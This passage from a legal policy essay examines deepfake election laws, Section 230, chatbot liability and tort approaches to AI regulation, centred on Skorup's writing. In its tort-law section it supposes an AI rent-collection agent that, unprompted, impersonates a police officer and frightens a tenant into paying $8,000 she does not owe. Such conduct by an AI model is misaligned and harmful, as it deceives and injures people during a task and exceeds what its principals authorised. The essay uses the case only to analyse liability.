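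X has made little more progress with its suit, which argued that Minnesota's law violated the Constitution and that Section 230 preempted it. In 2025 the judge paused the constitutional claims to await the Kohls appeal but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* that the judge denied X's request for an early win that December because X had not shown that the law could harm it. The judge dismissed the Section 230 claim and left the First Amendment claim undecided, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its suit, and Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to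 Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

California's AB 2839 had no criminal penalties, but Skorup thinks it had many of the same faults. It banned the malicious distribution of altered political media that could mislead a reasonable person, and it required parodists to label their work. Anyone who received such media could sue whoever distributed it, and the winner could recover legal fees. Skorup calls this a "bounty hunter" provision and says it invited millions of social media users to sue people who make memes. The law exempted broadcasters and newspapers in some circumstances but did not expressly exempt social media companies, so he thought they might be liable too.

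Skorup concedes that some deepfake laws may survive, particularly if they require only clear and simple disclosures. Since then, a court has rejected a label requirement too. Judge John Mendez, who had blocked almost all of California's AB 2839 in October 2024, struck it down in August 2025, ruling that it both censored and compelled speech. Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he did not consider the law the least restrictive way to protect elections. A rule that applied only to paid campaign advertisements might fare better, because it would not require comedians to label their parodies. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Montana sided with a political action committee accused of breaking another new deepfake law.

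### When the correction comes too late

The usual First Amendment answer to a lie is counterspeech, or letting other people expose it. Mendez relied on this answer when he first blocked AB 2839. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a filing that defends the law, Butler and Kortz argue that counterspeech often fails against deepfakes.

Butler and Kortz begin with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. The government could publish a list of recipients so that anyone could check such a claim, but no list could record everything a candidate has ever said. They also cite research in which people struggled to spot deepfake videos and overestimated their ability to do so.

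Counterspeech also needs time to work. Justice Louis Brandeis, whose 1927 opinion is a classic defence of it, recommended it "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. Before the 2024 election, a single post of a fake video showing someone destroying Pennsylvania ballots drew hundreds of thousands of views within hours. Butler and Kortz cite a study of Twitter in which false stories were 70 percent more likely than true ones to be retweeted and reached their first 1,500 people six times faster. They add that a correction may never reach the people who were fooled, because recommendation algorithms tend to show users more of what they already like.

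This is a serious argument, especially when a fake video released the night before a vote shows an election official giving the wrong polling date. The evidence is more mixed. The Twitter study, published in 2018, covered false news in general, so it cannot show that deepfakes spread faster than other lies. American intelligence agencies publicly identified the ballot video as a Russian fake, although that does not show how many of its viewers heard the correction. In the Minnesota case, the state filed two expert declarations that counterspeech was not enough, but the judge excluded one because it cited articles that ChatGPT had invented.

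The argument about speed also counts against AB 2839 itself. A private lawsuit is slower than a press conference, so its main use before an election would be to frighten people out of posting. Skorup quotes someone who helped draft the law as saying this was the goal. If time is the problem, a rule that makes platforms remove a video within days fits better than a right to sue afterwards. The same point weakens Skorup's general preference for after-the-fact remedies, because damages awarded after an election cannot change how people voted.

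Butler and Kortz also defend AB 2839 by arguing that many of its uses resemble older laws against impersonating officials or exploiting someone's likeness. But if those laws already cover the worst deepfakes, Skorup could fairly ask what the new one adds. California would have to point to cases the older laws miss, where its restriction is hardest to defend by analogy.

### The platforms' case in *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*

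California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to label some election deepfakes and remove others. Platforms had to remove them within 72 hours of a report, according to Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Candidates and prosecutors could sue a platform that failed to act. X, The Babylon Bee (a satirical site) and others challenged the law, and Mendez struck it down in August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. This time he relied on Section 230, observing that the platforms had nothing to do with making the videos.

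After California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, Skorup and two Cato colleagues supported the challengers in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiff-Appellees* (Berry, Skorup and Rutzick, March 2026). The brief starts from the courts' test for Section 230, which requires that the defendant provide or use an online service, that the claim treat it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else have provided the content. Social networks are plainly online services and their users make the videos, so the case depends on whether AB 2655 treats the platforms as publishers.

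Suppose a voter reports a video in which a candidate for mayor appears to insult veterans. The platform can't just accept the report, because the voter may be mistaken or may support the other candidate. Someone has to watch the video, decide whether it is "materially deceptive" under AB 2655, and remove it, label it or leave it alone. The Ninth Circuit has described publishing as reviewing, editing and deciding whether to publish other people's content. Berry and colleagues conclude that AB 2655 makes platforms do a publisher's work and penalises them for doing it wrongly. A platform that refused to comply would face a court order and, if it still refused, contempt sanctions. Section 230 bars states from imposing that kind of liability, so it preempts the law.

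California answers that the law regulates platforms only as distributors. It says a platform has no duty until a user reports something, at which point the platform is like a bookseller who has been told what is in a book. The common law treated distributors differently from publishers, and Section 230 mentions only publishers and speakers.

The Cato lawyers first reply, drawing on Skorup and Huddleston's article, that courts had already blurred the line between publishers and distributors by 1996. This reply is the weaker one, as the tavern wall example suggests, because courts had blurred the line mostly by asking whether publishers were at fault, and a company that ignores a warning may well be at fault. Their second, better reply is that *Zeran* held that Section 230 covers distributors too. California's Supreme Court agreed in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), reasoning that liability on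 notice would push services to delete lawful speech. Neither decision binds the Ninth Circuit, but the state has to argue against nearly thirty years of precedent.

They also warn that states could create fifty competing speech codes. Republican states might order platforms to remove some LGBTQ content, Democratic states might order them to remove medical misinformation, and both might ban "election disinformation" but define it differently. Skorup wants states to have a say over low-flying drones, but he prefers one national rule for online speech because a post reaches every state at once. That is a sound practical reason for Congress to set the rule, though it does not prove that Congress meant to protect platforms that had been warned.

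The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled yet. If the challengers win on Section 230 alone, Congress could amend that statute to allow takedown laws. Those laws would then have to survive First Amendment challenges, and a court has already struck down AB 2839 on First Amendment grounds.

### A chatbot's own words

In all of these cases, a user posted the video and a platform carried it. Section 230 fits less well when the company's own software writes the words. For example, a chatbot asked about a local dentist might make up a fraud conviction that no user or website had mentioned. Section 230 protects a service only against claims over information from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that trained the model and runs it seems to be at least partly responsible.

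An older case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), supports the same conclusion. It involved a flat-sharing website that made users choose from menus about sex and sexual orientation. The Ninth Circuit held that a site loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The website later won on other grounds, but the principle survived. A chatbot that composes a whole false accusation contributes far more to the unlawful content than a menu does.

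Companies would have a better argument for immunity when a chatbot quotes a newspaper accurately or polishes an accusation that the user typed in, because another person then supplied the harmful claim. Protection might therefore vary from one answer to the next, and between services run by the same company. A social network that also offers an AI video generator could be immune for hosting a user's deepfake but still face liability for helping to make it.

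Skorup does not appear to have taken a public position on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. The Cato brief concerns only content that users provide, and his 2020 article could support inferences either way. Its practical argument would help AI companies, since nobody can check every answer before a chatbot gives it, just as no newspaper could verify every agency story. But Skorup and Huddleston also rely on the principle that the law should normally punish whoever committed the wrong, and in the dentist's case there is no other author to punish.

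The common-law trend they describe therefore seems to lead to liability for fault, rather than full immunity or strict liability. The dentist would have to show that the company had been careless, perhaps by ignoring earlier complaints about the same fabrication, but the company holds most of the evidence about how its model was trained and tested. Suits such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* have begun to raise the question of what care a chatbot company owes the public.

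## Can courts and existing law govern AI?

Skorup has written less about AI than about drones or online speech, and his AI work mainly covers legal help from AI and government surveillance. He does not appear to have published a view on the AI bills before state legislatures, on whether Congress should preempt them, or on when an AI developer should be liable for an injury. Other scholars have argued at length that courts can handle AI under existing law. Their argument closely fits his approach, but he has not made it.

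### Cheaper legal help and more lawsuits

Skorup and the lawyer Anastasia Boden wrote "Welcoming Our AI Overlords and Improving Americans' Access to Justice" for a Washington symposium in October 2024. According to the programme, the Federalist Society's *The Future of Law in an AI World* (2024), their panel was to discuss how AI could give more litigants access to legal services, and which regulations might prevent this. The panel's title also mentioned federal regulators, a reference to a separate paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on AI's role in agency decisions.

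One obstacle to AI legal help is the ban on practising law without a licence, which each state defines for itself. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) calls this variation a significant barrier to tools that help people with everyday legal problems. If a tenant shows a chatbot an eviction notice, explaining what the notice means is probably safe, but telling the tenant which defence to raise may count as practising law. The company would have to work out what each state allows.

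Federal appeals judge Stephanos Bibas wants to loosen such rules. Bibas (2025), in *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, observes that American courts work for disputes worth $50,000 or more, because lawyers will take those cases for a share of the winnings. Most disputes are smaller. If AI made small claims cheap to bring, the threat of a lawsuit would become more credible.

It could also swamp the courts. Arbel (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama, warns that judges and legislatures have usually responded to floods of cases by tightening procedures and even narrowing people's rights. People who previously couldn't get into court might then get there but have fewer rights to claim. He wants courts to use AI themselves to handle more cases, which requires public money and new procedures as well as deregulation.

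Someone must also pay when the chatbot gets the law wrong and the tenant loses the flat. A client can sue a human lawyer for malpractice. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), from the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, reports that legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced over 800 AI bills in 2026 by March. One of them, in New York, covers liability for chatbots' legal advice. The foundation considers the volume of bills premature, but anyone who wants to replace the licence requirement with lawsuits has a reason to support a bill that lets people sue.

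### Stricter rules for the police

Skorup is far less permissive when government uses AI. The Federalist Society lists two of his talks to law students with titles about whether AI will lead to prosperity or a "surveillance state". In an article for Mercatus, he wrote that police and state agencies should at least need approval from officials who answer to voters, such as state attorneys general, to gather social media posts or buy personal data on the open market. He also wrote that advisory committees should review how agencies use such data with AI.

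At Cato, Skorup has addressed the subject in a court case over licence-plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia. The city runs nearly 200 of them, which use AI to record each passing car's make, colour and distinguishing marks, including bumper stickers. It keeps the records for 21 days, and an officer can chart a car's movements with a few keystrokes. Two residents sued, and a federal trial judge ruled against them because the cameras did not capture all their movements. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, Bondank-Harmon, Skorup and Cavedon (2026) compare the system to the general warrants that let British officials search colonists' homes without suspecting anyone in particular. They warn that the judge's rule would let police use almost any technology without a warrant, as long as it did not track all of a person's movements.

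In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a Virginia bank robbery used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over records of the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Cavedon, Skorup and Bondank (2026), in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, asked the Supreme Court to side with the suspect, arguing that state law and Google's own user agreements may make location records the user's property even though Google stores them. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes this passage. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* credits *Chatrie* with recognising that constitutional protections survive when technology makes surveillance easier.

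A warrant requirement is an ex ante rule, because the police must persuade a judge before they search. Skorup can defend applying such a rule to the police but not to private companies. Residents cannot choose another police department, officials often have legal immunity, and most people never learn that a camera recorded them. But a job applicant may also never learn that hiring software rejected her. If hidden harm justifies checking the police in advance, supporters of light-touch regulation need to explain why it never justifies doing the same to a private company.

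### The case for waiting

The argument for governing AI through common law begins with the duties that everyone already has. Tort law covers a vast range of risky activity by default, as the legal website Lawfare points out, so AI developers have always been subject to it. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to collect overdue rent, and the agent, without anyone telling it to, poses as a police officer and frightens a tenant into sending $8,000 she does not owe. She can sue without an AI statute by claiming that the landlord or the developer failed to take reasonable care.

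A judge would then hear evidence about what this agent did and what its makers knew. The ruling would settle one dispute, and later judges could extend or narrow it as they saw more cases. Courts handled early cars this way. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wooden wheel collapsed and injured a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Manufacturers had generally been liable only to their direct customers, but New York's highest court held that Buick owed a duty of care to whoever was likely to use the car. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, says this flexibility is why tort law has always been able to handle new technology.

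A legislature acting early has no such evidence. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. He objects to calls to "future proof" the law with a new statute for each technological threat, and notes that members of one recent Congress proposed over 150 bills on AI. He argues that legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop, and that companies already in the market can influence the rules. He concludes that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". He denies that this defends the status quo, since he wants both law and technology to keep evolving.

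The history is more mixed than this suggests. Fifty years after *MacPherson*, Congress decided that lawsuits had not made cars safe enough and authorised federal safety standards. Section 230 is also a technology-specific statute, passed when few Americans were online, and Skorup thinks Congress got it largely right. A supporter of restraint could answer that Section 230 removed liability instead of adding duties. That is a reason to prefer early statutes that remove liability, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that legislators know too little to act early.

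### What *Garcia* settled

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of this approach. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google under laws that predated chatbots. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective products.

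The company replied that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote, and that the precedents protecting books, films and video games should also cover chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts that she accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also treated the app as a product, but only for some purposes. According to Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Garcia could sue over missing age checks and weak controls on indecent content, but could not base a product claim on the ideas in the conversations.

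This careful ruling supports the view that judges can adapt old categories to new products, but it decided only that Garcia could try to prove her case. FIRE, a free speech group, supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warning of devastating consequences if courts denied that chatbot output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the chatbot caused the death or an appeals court had ruled on the speech question. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

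Settlements are a problem for anyone who expects judges to learn from real disputes. A grieving family may sensibly prefer money and an end to the case, and a company that fears a bad precedent has good reason to pay to avoid a ruling. The public then learns less than it could have from the lawsuit. Lawsuits can still change behaviour without a verdict. In late 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, although regulators and legislators were also pressing the company by then.

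### Late, hard to prove and too large to pay

The tenant who lost $8,000 would have trouble proving her case. Lior sees the "black box" as the main difficulty, because even an AI system's programmers may be unable to explain why it acted as it did. The tenant would have to show that the developer was careless and that better training or testing would have prevented the fraud. Even if she obtained the developer's records, hiring an expert to interpret them could cost more than she lost. Many courts would also hesitate to award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss or distress.

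In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes that judges adjust negligence law to deal with both problems. He would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which would surely include impersonating a police officer to extract money. He would also borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a new kettle explodes in ordinary use, a jury may infer that it was defective without learning which part failed. The tenant could likewise ask a jury to infer carelessness from what the agent did.

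Skorup could accept these changes more easily than a new agency, because judges would make them in response to actual cases. He might still worry that juries would draw the inference too often. Even a careful developer will occasionally release a model that does something terrible, and if juries treated every such event as proof of carelessness, fault-based liability would become strict liability in practice.

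In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for harm from dangerous AI systems, much as courts already apply it to blasting with explosives. Under negligence, a victim must point to a precaution that the developer should have taken. Perhaps nobody yet knows which precautions work for advanced AI, and strict liability would give developers a reason to look for them.

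Weil is most concerned about disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $5 million a year. The threat of a lawsuit gives it one-twentieth of the incentive it should have. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no lawsuit.

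Weil would have courts add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, to reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked. If such an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, a court would have to add $9.5 billion to the award to supply the missing $95 million a year on average. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

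An obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. A jury would have to set damages for a disaster that had not happened, which is the kind of speculation that light-touch regulation is meant to avoid. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual injury, and Weil's method could require hundreds of times that compensation. Skorup might find compulsory insurance easier to accept, since he already expects drone operators to carry insurance, and a private insurer would judge the risk instead of an agency. But compulsory insurance would still be an ex ante rule, and an insurer could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster either.

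These replies show how hard it is to fix the incentive through damages, but the incentive is still too weak. For ordinary injuries, a late and imperfect lawsuit may well be better than a licensing agency that large companies come to control. But if a catastrophe caused more damage than anyone could pay for, the alternative to some control in advance would be almost no legal deterrent.

Free-market writers also have doubts about the courts. R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* grants that case-by-case tort law would be hard to oppose if courts were expert and efficient and people brought only well-founded suits. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) says judges and state legislators lack the tools to make AI liability consistent across the country. A developer may find one federal rule less burdensome than fifty versions of negligence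 law.

### State law or one national rule?

Skorup's positions on whether rules should vary between states are in tension. He favours state authority over low-flying drones but one national rule for online speech, and AI could fit either model.

Assigning authority according to where effects occur would reconcile these positions in the way that best fits Skorup's reasoning, since the effects are mostly local for a drone and national for an online post. A state could then decide how its police use cameras or whether its courts accept filings drafted by a chatbot, while Congress would set any rules on how developers train models they release nationwide.

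State tort law can have national effects. A carmaker sells the same car everywhere, yet a jury in any state can find its design defective. If national effects were enough to displace state authority, they would block many of the state lawsuits that light-touch regulation relies on. Section 230 is an example of this danger, since it gives platforms one national rule partly by blocking state claims and does not replace them with federal ones.

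In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the department announced a task force to do so the next month, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*. Kevin Frazier, who appeared on a panel with Skorup in 2024, has since written a Cato paper in favour of a national approach. In *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), Frazier argues that the Constitution stops states from obstructing the conditions a national market requires. Skorup has not publicly adopted that argument.

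Preemption proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, so states would lose their AI statutes but keep negligence and fraud law. This compromise may appeal to someone who trusts the common law, but the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means. If a state court adopted Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine for AI models, a developer could argue that the court had made an AI-specific rule and that federal law preempted it. A statute that expressly preserved tort claims, including new ones that judges develop, would fit Skorup's general approach better.

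### Lawsuits that speech law blocks

Skorup's defence of online speech creates a further difficulty for light-touch regulation, which offers lawsuits as the alternative to new rules. The First Amendment and Section 230 prevent some people from suing, so a critic could say that they would have neither lawsuits nor new rules to protect them.

Lyons's *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) argues that many chatbot outputs deserve First Amendment protection, but that courts can still punish content that falls outside it. He would judge a rule by its purpose and its effect on speech. A person can be sued for defamation or fraud, and a company should not escape liability because its software wrote the words. Garcia's complaint about missing age checks concerned how the app worked, so a court could hear it without judging the conversation. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment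 Protects AI* (2026) warns against going further, because a government that controlled AI outputs could shape how people understand the past and the present. Skorup could hold all of these views, since he would protect lawful speech from special rules and leave the older exceptions in place.

Bad advice does not fit this scheme well. In 1988 two people ate mushrooms that a published guide had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher for negligence and for selling a defective product, and lost. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, describes the Ninth Circuit's decision as pivotal for the relationship between free speech and liability. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which earlier judges had treated as products because pilots use them as instruments, like a compass. An app that identifies mushrooms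 from photographs resembles both, because it answers in sentences as a book does, but its user relies on it as an instrument.

Skorup's colleagues may have made the line between design and speech harder to draw. In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) argue that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices in building its AI model, Claude. The brief, which Skorup did not write, objects to the Pentagon's punishing Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on military use and mass surveillance. But a developer sued for negligence could use the same reasoning to argue that its training choices were editorial decisions. A court could reply that the Pentagon singled out one company for its views, while negligence law applies to everyone. That reply should be enough in a case about age checks, but it is weaker for the mushroom app, where the jury would have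 to decide whether the app's answer itself was wrong.
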